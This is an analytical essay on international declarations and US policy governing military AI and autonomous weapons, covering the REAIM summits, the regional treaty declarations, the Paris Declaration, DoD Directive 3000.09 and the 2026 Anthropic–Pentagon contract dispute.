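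It isn't clear why the nuclear statement was dropped. Britain and France are unlikely to have objected, because they had made the same commitment with the United States in a 2022 working paper for a review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (SIPRI, *Advancing governance at the nexus*, 2025). Perhaps governments that oppose nuclear weapons altogether did not want to endorse rules for using them. When the same wording reappeared at a 2024 summit, diplomats added a reminder of the goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

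American policy on this point had not changed. Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters in 2024 that "we would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI", according to Nordot.

The revision coincided with a large gain in support. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, notes that no other country publicly signed the February draft, while more than 50 joined the new one. The paper still recommends that the United States seek agreement on the nuclear rules. The deletions may have helped, but so may nine months of work with allies, and the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

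### Who endorsed it, and what happened next

The number of endorsing states rose from 32 at the start of November 2023 to 47 later that month, Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* for the Pentagon's news service. It had reached 54 by March 2024, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. Neither China nor Russia was among the 54.

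An early list of endorsing states in the U.S. State Department's release on the declaration (2023) includes Britain, South Korea and Turkey, but not India, Israel or Pakistan. Britain, South Korea and Turkey had resisted earlier steps against autonomous weapons, and France and Germany had hoped that governments like these would accept a political declaration. The United States won their support when France and Germany had not, partly because it worked outside the CCW and partly because it asked for less.

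On 19 and 20 March 2024, the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at a meeting on military AI. Much of the agenda came from Pentagon practice, including an online toolkit for officials who manage AI projects, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The participants set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the one on assurance, which covered the most technical measures. Austria, Canada and Portugal led the other two. The full group planned to meet again the following year.

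Just Security reports that the process stopped after the change of administration in 2025. *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a US shift from multilateral leadership to a more isolationist position. The United States now argues at the United Nations that deciding the future of AI there would grossly violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

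The declaration has no expiry date and no procedure for leaving, so the text still stands. The United States committed to "pursue continued discussions among the endorsing States" but has abandoned the meetings it set up for these discussions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes the training and support for other countries under the declaration as work "previously done", and suggests that another group of states take it over.

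American domestic policy still includes accountability. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a chain of command from the American people through the president "to the warfighter", in which commanders and agency heads remain accountable. This is similar to the declaration's line on the chain of command. The memorandum differs in that a president can rewrite it without consulting anyone abroad, and other governments have no forum in which to ask how it works.

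### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The United States unveiled its declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. Each of the three summits so far has produced its own non-binding text on military AI in general. States, companies, universities and other organisations can support these texts.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China | Russia |
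|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, later 45 | No | No | No |

The figure for The Hague comes from Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, although Reuters reported more than 60. Every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia agreed to the text. The hosts had not invited Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

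In the REAIM Call to Action (2023), endorsers promised to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when using AI. They did not mention human control but stressed "human oversight", "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This qualification can support opposite conclusions. If an operator has two seconds to react, a government might decide to slow the weapon down, or that two seconds of oversight is all anyone can expect. The endorsers also recognised that adopting AI too slowly could put an armed force at a disadvantage.

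The Seoul text is the firmest of the three on human control. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024) includes the principle that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines", and calls for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". It also repeats, almost word for word, the nuclear statement that the United States had dropped from its own declaration ten months earlier. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) counted 61 supporting states, including the United States.

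China signed the text in The Hague but not the one in Seoul, according to a Reuters report published by Swissinfo. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that the first text was about shared understanding and that the second moved towards action. China may have objected to the greater detail or to the nuclear wording, but its refusal alone does not establish why it didn't sign.

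The Pathways to Action, the REAIM text from the A Coruña summit, went further than earlier texts on accountability but retreated on control. It refers to accountability for omissions as well as actions, and to responsibility resting with states and individuals "rather than machines and algorithms". It recommends audit trails, incident reports, digital forensics and reviews after an operation, which would give investigators more evidence than any of the earlier texts would have. If a munition searching for radars hits a weather station, such records could show who chose the search area and whether anyone had tested the software for that area.

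The Pathways to Action rightly states that software that advises commanders should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". For AI in general, though, the degree of human involvement depends on the context, the task, the system, the operator's training and fatigue, and the balance of risks and benefits, with no minimum. The British government's "context-appropriate human involvement" has the same weakness. The Pathways to Action does not use the words "human control", and it again omits the nuclear statement.

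RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singapore school of international studies, found the nuclear omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. It cites a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, which every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on. This explanation only partly works, because Britain and France both endorsed the A Coruña text and had accepted human control of nuclear decisions in 2022. They may have objected to the UN resolution for other reasons. A commission set up by the summit process wanted to go much further, with a legally binding agreement on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the diplomats left that out too.

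Support fell at A Coruña. Thirty-five of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration at the summit, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS counted 40 later that month, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45, including Britain, France, Pakistan and Ukraine. RSIS attributes the fall to lost momentum after a delay of several months and to worsening relations between the United States and Europe, including the dispute over Greenland.

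The Netherlands and South Korea themselves sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI, to bring the summits' ideas to more countries. For this reason, RSIS disagrees with observers who thought that the newer UN process had drawn states away from the summits. By July 2026, *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) was treating the UN discussions as a forum in their own right. It is uncertain whether anyone will host a fourth summit.

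### The case against, and the reply

None of these texts prohibits a weapon, and critics noticed this at once. On the day the United States unveiled its declaration, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) described it as a positive signal but a poor answer to the risks of lethal autonomous weapons. Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, reported that human rights experts and academics objected to the Call to Action because it was not binding and did not deal with AI-guided drones that could kill with no human intervention.

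Under the American declaration, an army could use a weapon that France would call fully autonomous, as long as the army followed the measures on review, testing, training and oversight. The rule on well-defined uses might be hard to apply to a weapon that rewrites its own mission, but a government could describe the use broadly enough to comply.

Critics also charge that governments use these texts to avoid a treaty. CNAS, which backs the declaration, gives this charge some support. It writes that the United States has "historically resisted full bans in favor of a softer approach" and that the declaration set out this approach ahead of new UN talks on autonomous weapons. But the United States had rejected a treaty for years before it wrote the declaration, so the declaration did not cause that position and at most gave Washington a better alternative to offer than simply refusing.

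Supporters can reply that the texts include states that would not join a treaty. This was a strong argument in 2023, when the United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action and several governments that opposed new law endorsed the American declaration. It is much weaker now that China has dropped out, after one summit, and the United States has not signed the third text. Russia never joined. The states still endorsing are mostly middle powers, many of them already willing to negotiate on autonomous weapons.

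The reply is more convincing for systems than for states. Software that picks out targets for a human crew may shape far more attacks than any autonomous munition does. The American declaration and the Pathways to Action both apply to this software, though their rules are vague, while a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover it.

A government can support political declarations and still seek binding rules. Austria chaired a working group under the American declaration in 2024 and endorsed the A Coruña text in 2026. That September it asked in Geneva for a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

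## The regional declarations for a treaty and the Paris Declaration of 2025

Eight days after the United States unveiled its declaration in The Hague, 33 states from Latin America and the Caribbean issued a very different declaration, the Belén communiqué, calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their representatives agreed it at a meeting in Costa Rica on 23 and 24 February 2023. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) issued a similar declaration that September, and representatives of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) issued another in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024.

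In these texts, governments mostly promise to work for a treaty and say little about how they would use autonomous weapons of their own. Few of them have large autonomous weapons programs. In Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch name ten countries that are investing heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons, none of them in Latin America, the Caribbean or West Africa.

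Unlike the regional declarations for a treaty, the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems, from February 2025, is a promise by its signatories, most of them European, about their own conduct. How far it restrains them depends largely on how the word "completely" is interpreted.

### What the regional texts cover

The Belén states wanted a binding instrument "with prohibitions and regulations with regard to autonomy in weapons systems". This phrase is broad enough to cover missile defences and the radar-hunting munition, regardless of who supervises them, and read literally it would even cover a missile that only steers itself. By asking for both prohibitions and regulations, the states also adopted a two-tier approach, but they did not specify which weapons would be prohibited and which regulated.

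The Belén states considered it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control", partly to prevent the further dehumanisation of warfare and partly to ensure "individual accountability and state responsibility". Individual accountability means that a commander, for instance, can face trial for an unlawful attack. State responsibility means that the government must answer to other countries and may owe compensation. The Belén states thus treated accountability as dependent on human control, a connection that is absent from the GGE's guiding principles.

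The Belén states also took a different view of the law from the United States, whose declaration adds no legal obligations. They called for "developing and strengthening the international legal framework", which implies that existing law is not enough. They also invoked the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

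CARICOM used similar language after a conference in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, on 5 and 6 September 2023. It called for the "urgent pursuit" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations on autonomous weapons systems. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, the declaration also stresses the danger that criminals and terrorist groups will acquire these weapons. CARICOM's agency for crime and security helped to organise the conference, which may explain the emphasis. A small island state probably has more to fear from a smuggled drone than from a foreign army. The American and French texts offer little protection against that threat, because gangs will not follow rules about responsible chains of command, but a treaty that restricted transfers might offer more.

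The West African states shared this worry, predicting in ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024) that autonomous weapons would become easy to copy and trade, and that armed groups would get them. They linked this risk to their region's history, in which poor international regulation of the arms traffic had made conflict and terrorism worse.

The Freetown communiqué does not define an autonomous weapon. In the preamble, the states call meaningful human control "critical for upholding ethical, legal and humanitarian obligations", but the commitments at the end are all about diplomacy and do not mention it. The word "accountability" does not appear. The closest the West African states came was to include international criminal law, under which courts try individuals, among the bodies of law that new binding rules should strengthen.

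Leaving the weapon undefined does less harm here than in Britain's promise to have no fully autonomous weapons, because governments that call for negotiations will have to settle the definition during those talks. But it also means nobody yet knows how much these states agree on. A state could endorse all three regional texts and still reject the ban that campaigners want on weapons that target people.

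### How a non-binding text can win votes for a treaty

Extra supporters make little difference in the CCW, where one objection can block a decision however many states support it. They matter much more in the UN General Assembly or at a conference organised by interested states. Docherty and Wareham wanted to move the talks to one of these forums. They pointed to the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the UN, and to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which began in the General Assembly. They argued that like-minded states can finish a strong treaty in 15 months or less if they are able to vote.

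Within two weeks of the Belén communiqué, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons represent urgent humanitarian priority today* noted that some of the countries that endorsed it were not in the CCW. Those countries had no vote in Geneva, but each has one vote in the General Assembly, as the United States does. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* welcomed the communiqué for bringing Caribbean states into the discussion and for making political work outside the CCW seem normal. The Belén states had mentioned "other multilateral fora" without choosing one.

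A regional text also saves work for small foreign ministries, which may have no specialist in weapons law. With an agreed regional position, their diplomats know how to vote. CARICOM's members already act together on disarmament. On 2 October 2023, less than four weeks after the Port of Spain conference, Jamaica's ambassador spoke for all 14 of them in the General Assembly's disarmament committee (Wallace, 2023, *First Committee General Debate*).

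Later conferences can build on earlier ones. *Regulating autonomous weapons*, a message from the ICRC's director for the Americas to the Port of Spain conference, lists the texts that followed Belén in the same year, including a resolution of the Organization of American States, a communiqué from a Central American regional body and a resolution of the Central American Parliament. SEGIB's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* took the Belén position to the Ibero-American states, which include Spain and Portugal. Soka Gakkai International's *The Caribbean Community Holds a Regional Conference Exploring the Human Impacts* cites Costa Rica's UN ambassador, who described the CARICOM declaration as a step on from Belén towards negotiations. The West African states cited both the Belén and CARICOM texts in Freetown. Nigeria, an ECOWAS member, had sent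 observers to Costa Rica.

It is less clear whether these declarations changed any government's mind. Docherty and Wareham note that the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 125 states, already favoured a binding treaty. The West African states recalled that the African Group at the UN had called for one in 2021. The CARICOM declaration can have added few new countries, because nearly every state in the region had already endorsed Belén. So the regional texts probably did more to turn loose support into a stated priority than to win new supporters. In the Freetown communiqué, the representatives endorsed only "the process of working towards the emergence of a common regional position", which suggests that West Africa did not quite have one.

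The group of states willing to negotiate has grown since then. In September 2025, 42 states backed the GGE's draft as a basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The regional conferences may have helped, but the 42 also included France and Germany, which had their own reasons for backing the draft.

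Votes also cannot make a military power join a treaty, so one written by a majority would not bind the states that stayed out. Stop Killer Robots' *Significant act of political leadership as 33 Latin American and Caribbean States* lists 13 countries that observed the conference in Costa Rica, among them Russia and the United States, two of the states that most resisted negotiations.

InDepthNews' *Caribbean Moving Against Killer Robots* reports one sign of domestic action: Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general planned to recommend national legislation on autonomous weapons to the cabinet. A small state can legislate without waiting for the Geneva talks, and a law on imports and policing would address the threat that worried the Caribbean governments most.

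### What the signatories promised in Paris

France promoted the Paris Declaration at the AI Action Summit, which was mostly about civilian AI. *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, published by the Dutch research institute HCSS, reports that 26 states signed the declaration at first, compared with 60 for the summit's general statement on AI. France later counted 28 supporters.

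The central pledge of the Paris Declaration appears in French in Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026), *Amendement N° AE2*, an amendment to a draft resolution in France's National Assembly. The signatories promise never to let an autonomous weapon system make a life-or-death decision while operating "complètement en dehors du contrôle humain" (completely outside human control). They also promise to ensure that humans remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI in the military domain. The second promise is much broader because it covers software that recommends targets to a human crew as well as weapons.

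The pledge is narrower than the one France proposed in 2021, which also ruled out developing or acquiring the weapons. The signatories in Paris promised only not to authorise certain decisions. A government could build and test a weapon capable of such decisions without breaking the pledge, as long as it never let the weapon make one. France seems to want that freedom. *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, its submission to the UN Secretary-General on military AI, argues against sweeping bans on research, on the grounds that France needs to understand weapons its adversaries might use, even if it would not use them itself.

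The words "life-or-death decision" narrow the pledge further. A strike on a radar involves such a decision if technicians are beside it, but may not if the radar is unattended, and a munition that detects only radar signals cannot distinguish the two cases.

The reference to the chain of command is the most confusing part. In the wording that Saintoul and colleagues quote, the weapon operates completely outside human control "et sous une chaine de commandement responsable" ("and under a responsible chain of command"). Taken literally, the pledge would cover only weapons that had escaped human control but remained under a chain of command, which nobody can have intended. France's paraphrase, in which the weapon operates totally outside human control and a responsible chain of command, makes more sense. But it is still unclear whether a weapon must lack both to be covered or whether lacking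 one is enough. If it must lack both, any munition launched on an officer's orders is probably exempt, because the officer belongs to a chain of command.

### A weapon that nobody controls after launch

It is hard for the signatories to decide whether a radar-hunting munition without a radio link operates completely outside human control after launch. Its commander sets the target type, area and time, but nobody has any further part in the attack once it is launched.

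A strict reader would answer yes, because the pledge concerns how a weapon is operating when the decision happens, and nobody can influence the munition at that moment. If it finds two radars and dives at the one with people beside it, no human chose that radar over the other. The declaration's title refers to "maintaining" human control, which suggests control that lasts beyond the launch. If ordering the launch were enough control, the pledge would exclude nothing, because people launch every weapon.

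France's submission gives the strict reading some further support. France says a commander or operator must be able to use their own judgment to check whether an AI system's results are correct and match the orders given, and to set them aside if necessary. It also mentions the legal duty to gather up-to-date information. Nobody can do either for a munition that is out of contact. This support is inconclusive, though, because France seems to have been thinking mainly of software that advises people.

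A lenient reader would argue that the munition is not "completely" outside human control, because the commander exercised considerable control by choosing the target type, the area and the time. In its 2024 submission on autonomous weapons, France argued that states can ensure sufficient control over "partially autonomous" weapons through policies and measures "across the life cycle of the system", which include measures taken long before an attack. The Paris wording also closely follows France's earlier two-tier proposals, and the munition does not meet the French test for a fully autonomous weapon because it never changes its own mission.

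France probably meant the lenient reading, since it promoted the text and had used nearly the same words for years. This reading also withstands the strict reader's best argument, because the pledge would still exclude a weapon that gives itself a new mission, even if few armies have one. France's submission also supports the lenient reading, since it explains that commanders should give a system more or less freedom depending on the intensity of the conflict, and that the technology should let them do so.

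But the other signatories did not necessarily adopt French definitions along with the French wording. Even on the lenient reading, orders given before launch must at some point become too broad to count as control, and the pledge does not define that point. One signatory could treat a munition with very broad orders as completely outside human control while another launched it, and both could claim to be keeping the pledge.

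### Reactions and follow-up

*World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the United States and Britain signed none of the summit's three statements. A British spokesperson complained of a lack of practical clarity on AI governance and too little attention to national security, though this seems to have been about the summit's general statement. The article describes the military declaration as calling for restrictions on "fully autonomous" systems. This is a natural summary of a pledge about weapons completely outside human control, but it reopens the disagreements over what "fully" means.

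The absence of the United States and the United Kingdom was awkward for France, whose submission had called the participation of states that develop and use military AI systems an absolute necessity and had favored decisions by consensus. The regional declarations instead aim to gather as many states as possible and let the military powers decide later whether to join. With fewer than 30 supporters, the Paris Declaration lacked the broad support that the regional declarations seek, and it also lacked two of the powers that France thought essential.

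Sofia Romansky, an analyst at HCSS who spoke at a military event alongside the summit, found that the summit's documents did not "establish concrete and immediate governance measures". Romansky still saw some value in them as a sign that several important governments remained committed to responsible AI, and thought a common language about the risks was emerging. Romansky thought the next step was to work out who is responsible, in what contexts and to what effect.

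Campaigners at the time of the summit wanted far more. In *AI Action Summit*, the digital rights group Access Now joined Amnesty International and more than 200 other organisations and individuals in calling for a halt to AI in the military "kill chain". They feared that people were already rubber-stamping killings at great speed. The Paris pledge on autonomous weapons would not stop this, because a person still formally approves each target. The promise that humans remain responsible does apply, but it doesn't specify how carefully they must review each target.

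France went into more detail about responsibility in its submission. It proposed that armed forces formally record who is responsible for command, control and execution, whatever tasks the AI performs, and define the responsibilities of those who develop, program and buy it. It also proposed a new legal review whenever a change to a system could significantly alter its effects. The other signatories did not commit to these proposals by signing the Paris Declaration.

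In July 2026, the French National Assembly considered a draft resolution in favour of a binding treaty and a common European position. Saintoul and other deputies from the left-wing party La France insoumise proposed adding a reference to the Paris Declaration, and the amendment passed. They described the pledge as a commitment never to use lethal autonomous weapons, which goes well beyond the declaration's wording, "completely outside human control". They also wrote that France needed to make the commitment more precise and act on it, with real control mechanisms and safeguards built into the algorithms from the start. They hoped negotiators would take this up if treaty talks began at the end of the year.

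## The United States directive and the 2026 contract dispute over "fully autonomous weapons"

The United States has had an official definition of an autonomous weapon since 2012, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09. The directive is an internal order that binds the department's own staff. It is not a commitment to other governments, and the department can change it at any time. The latest published text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

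Neither version of the directive contains the phrase "fully autonomous". But the directive's definitions became part of a dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, over an exception for "fully autonomous weapons".

### Three classes of weapon

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. The radar-hunting munition can fall into any of the three classes, depending on how its crew uses it.

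| Class in the 2023 text | Definition | The munition in this class | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected | An operator finds a radar on a screen and orders the strike | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | The munition picks a radar while an operator watches and can abort | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
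| Autonomous, without supervision | Selects and engages targets by itself after activation, and no operator can step in | The munition has no radio link after launch | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Under the US directive, supervised weapons are a subclass of autonomous weapons. A weapon whose operator has an abort button is therefore still autonomous, though it would not be under the German definition of 2018 or the Chinese one.

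The directive has a fairly good answer to Roff's question about whether "select" means "detect". A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, and even decide when to fire, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. So detecting a radar is not the same as selecting it. The 2023 revision blurred this distinction a little. It changed the definition of target selection from the "determination" that a target is to be engaged to the "identification" of a target for engagement, but a semi-autonomous weapon may also identify potential targets.

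The definitions also use different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets without an operator, but semi-autonomous if it "is intended to" engage only what an operator has selected. Some weapons meet both. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Under the 2023 directive, such a weapon avoids the senior review as semi-autonomous only if the department does not intend it to work autonomously in any mode, and commanders may not start using it autonomously without approval.

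The British government complained that definitions based on what a weapon could do leave out the controls on it. The American definition takes those controls into account, but this makes a weapon's classification depend on the department's intentions, which outsiders cannot inspect.

The directive excludes some weapons, including mines, which UNODA counts as having autonomous functions. It also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system.

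### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon generally needs approval twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

Before development, these officials must verify that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also need to see a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic testing. Before fielding, they check the test results, the training and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to its algorithms, target types or operating locations requires a new review.

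Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as they select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by selecting only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

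Phalanx fits the second exemption when it shoots down a missile under a sailor's supervision. The third exemption was added in 2023. The 2012 version barred exempt defences from selecting humans as targets, while the 2023 version restricts them to targeting equipment. The two rules are not quite equivalent, because a boat full of attackers presumably counts as equipment. Altmann made the same point about Germany's definition. The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons that select people as targets, but it requires senior approval for them.

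The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 directive excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 directive dropped that exception from the waiver clause, but a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews of weapons that the department buys or modifies.

The department has published too little to show how strict the review process is. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the department had granted waivers. Developers may also have kept an operator in the decision partly to avoid the review, in which case it worked as a deterrent. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still largely unforthcoming about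 how it applies the directive.

### Why the directive does not require a human in the loop

Neither version of the directive contains the phrase "human in the loop" or any rule that a weapon may attack only on a person's command. Its system of senior review would be pointless if the department had banned the weapons that go through it. Many people nevertheless believe that the directive requires a human in the loop, and even a defence official described it as keeping a human operator in the loop, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from June 2026.

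Under the directive, a weapon's design must let its commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A commander can exercise that judgment before launch and let the munition select the target, as is also the case under the American political declaration of 2023. The GGE's text of September 2026 contains a phrase similar to "appropriate levels of human judgment".

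The confusion is understandable, because American practice has often looked as if a rule required operators to select the targets. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, which gives programmes a good reason to leave target selection to operators. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive weapon that selects and attacks targets without an operator, but it also found no statement from the department that it had not.

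The department has never defined "appropriate levels". In a 2016 statement that Just Security cites, American diplomats defended this flexibility by arguing that the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. The argument has some merit, and Britain's defence ministry justifies its own flexible standard in much the same way. However, Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to clarify the standard. It concluded that the directive makes it easier for the United States to keep developing autonomous weapons, as long as they comply with existing law and the department's own procedures and ethical principles.

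Other provisions do partly define the standard. In 2012 the directive required a weapon to complete its attacks within a timeframe that matched the commander's and operator's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. In 2023 the department added geographic area and other limits to this requirement. A munition designed to search a valley for an hour should therefore not move on to the next valley. But the directive, like the American declaration, sets no maximum area or time.

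### From "human operator" to "operator"

The 2012 directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that could attack without further intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 revision changed this to "an operator" and renamed "human-supervised" weapons "operator-supervised". It also replaced "human control" over the selection of targets for semi-autonomous weapons with "operator control".

Software still cannot count as the operator, because the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". If it could, an AI program could select the targets for a missile and the missile would still be semi-autonomous, with no senior review. The 2012 glossary also defined an operator as a person, so the word "human" was already redundant.

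Deleting the word "human" was still unfortunate. Few people who quote a definition check the glossary for its other terms, and a department trying to reassure the public gained very little from the change. But restoring the word would not stop an operator from approving a program's whole list of targets without reading it, because the definition of an operator doesn't say how much the person must do.

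Officials presented the revision as modest. One called it "a clarification, not a major change" in a Department of Defense article. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes the revision as the first major update since 2012. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, had led the group that drafted the original.

The directive's requirement on human judgment used "shall" in 2012 and "will" in 2023, which Human Rights Watch criticised as weaker. The difference could matter a great deal in a treaty, but it probably matters less in an order to the Defense Department's own staff. The department kept "must" for the senior approvals.

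Second, the 2023 text drops a sentence about lost communications. The 2012 text required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform to be designed so that it would not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. A drone designed to select targets itself when an enemy jams its link would still have an autonomous mode, so it would still need senior approval. The rule has mostly survived, but designers now have to infer it from the definitions.

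### A tank formation that scatters

Semi-autonomous weapons can attack more than one target on a single order, because an operator may select a "specific target group". The department defined this term for the first time in 2023, as a discrete group such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a specific type, such as one model of tank.

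Under the American directive, a commander who loads a radar's profile into a munition has chosen a type of target but has not selected a target, so the munition counts as autonomous. France would call the same munition partially autonomous because it works within limits set by its commander.

Just Security tests the term with a hypothetical attack. Reconnaissance aircraft spot a particular formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The question is whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

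At launch the case is straightforward, because an operator has selected a discrete group and the swarm is meant to attack only that group. On arrival, the case depends on what information the drones have. If the brigade's sensors have tracked each tank continuously, the drones still have a list of targets that a person selected, even though the tanks are further apart.

Suppose instead that nobody has tracked the tanks. The formation had ten, and the drones now find eleven spread over several kilometres. One may belong to another unit, or its crew may be trying to surrender, but the drones can only recognise the model. They are searching for a type of target, which the definition specifically excludes. Confining the search to the original area makes a mistake less likely, but the drones are still looking for "tanks of this model in this area" rather than the formation that the operator selected.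 According to Just Security, a search of this kind would arguably break the chain of human judgment.

Under the directive, weapons that cannot complete an attack as their commander intended must stop or get more input from an operator. The drones could turn back, or send pictures and wait for someone to select the tanks again. Both become difficult if the enemy is jamming the link, which is also when an armed force would most want the drones to continue.

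The brigade could also argue that the swarm remained semi-autonomous throughout, because the definition depends on what the weapon "is intended to" engage, and everyone intended it to attack the formation. On this view, hitting the eleventh tank would be an unintended engagement, which the department treats as a risk to minimise, and would not show that the swarm was misclassified. The argument is weak if the designers knew that formations scatter and programmed the drones to search anyway, but more persuasive if they expected the tanks to stay together.

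The answer matters because a swarm designed to look for scattered tanks by itself needs senior review, while a semi-autonomous swarm does not. Just Security also finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm's attack then turned out to be unlawful. It recommends that the department state the limits of a specific target group. A rule on how long a selection stays valid would help, since an order to attack moving tanks goes out of date faster than an order to attack aircraft parked on an airfield.

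### What Anthropic refused and what the Pentagon demanded

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to require companies selling it AI models to accept "any lawful use" of them (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Association). Anthropic already supplied the department with models that ran on classified networks and helped with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. It objected to their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

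By late February the department was threatening to drop the company. On the night of Wednesday 25 February it sent what officials called their best and final offer, according to a CBS News report cited by Common Dreams, with a deadline that Friday. Anthropic rejected the offer on Thursday. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, set out the reasons. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and "Department of War" is a secondary name that the defence department has used since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains.)

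Amodei's statement calls partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy" and accepts that fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. He objected to using fully autonomous weapons now because, he said, current AI models were not reliable enough to run them and the guardrails needed to replace a soldier's judgment did not exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department had not accepted.

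The department denied wanting the uses that Anthropic refused. Sean Parnell, its chief spokesman, wrote that day that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in using AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". He called the suggestion that it did "fake". DW and other news organisations carried the statement. The department demanded that Anthropic let it use the models for any lawful purpose, instead of writing exceptions into the contract.

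### Two phrases for weapons without people

Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the dispute could rest on what each side meant by "autonomous". In Anthropic's short definition, given by Amodei, fully autonomous weapons "take humans out of the loop entirely" and select and engage targets automatically. Parnell did not define "human involvement", and his phrase did not follow the definition of an autonomous weapon system in the department's directive.

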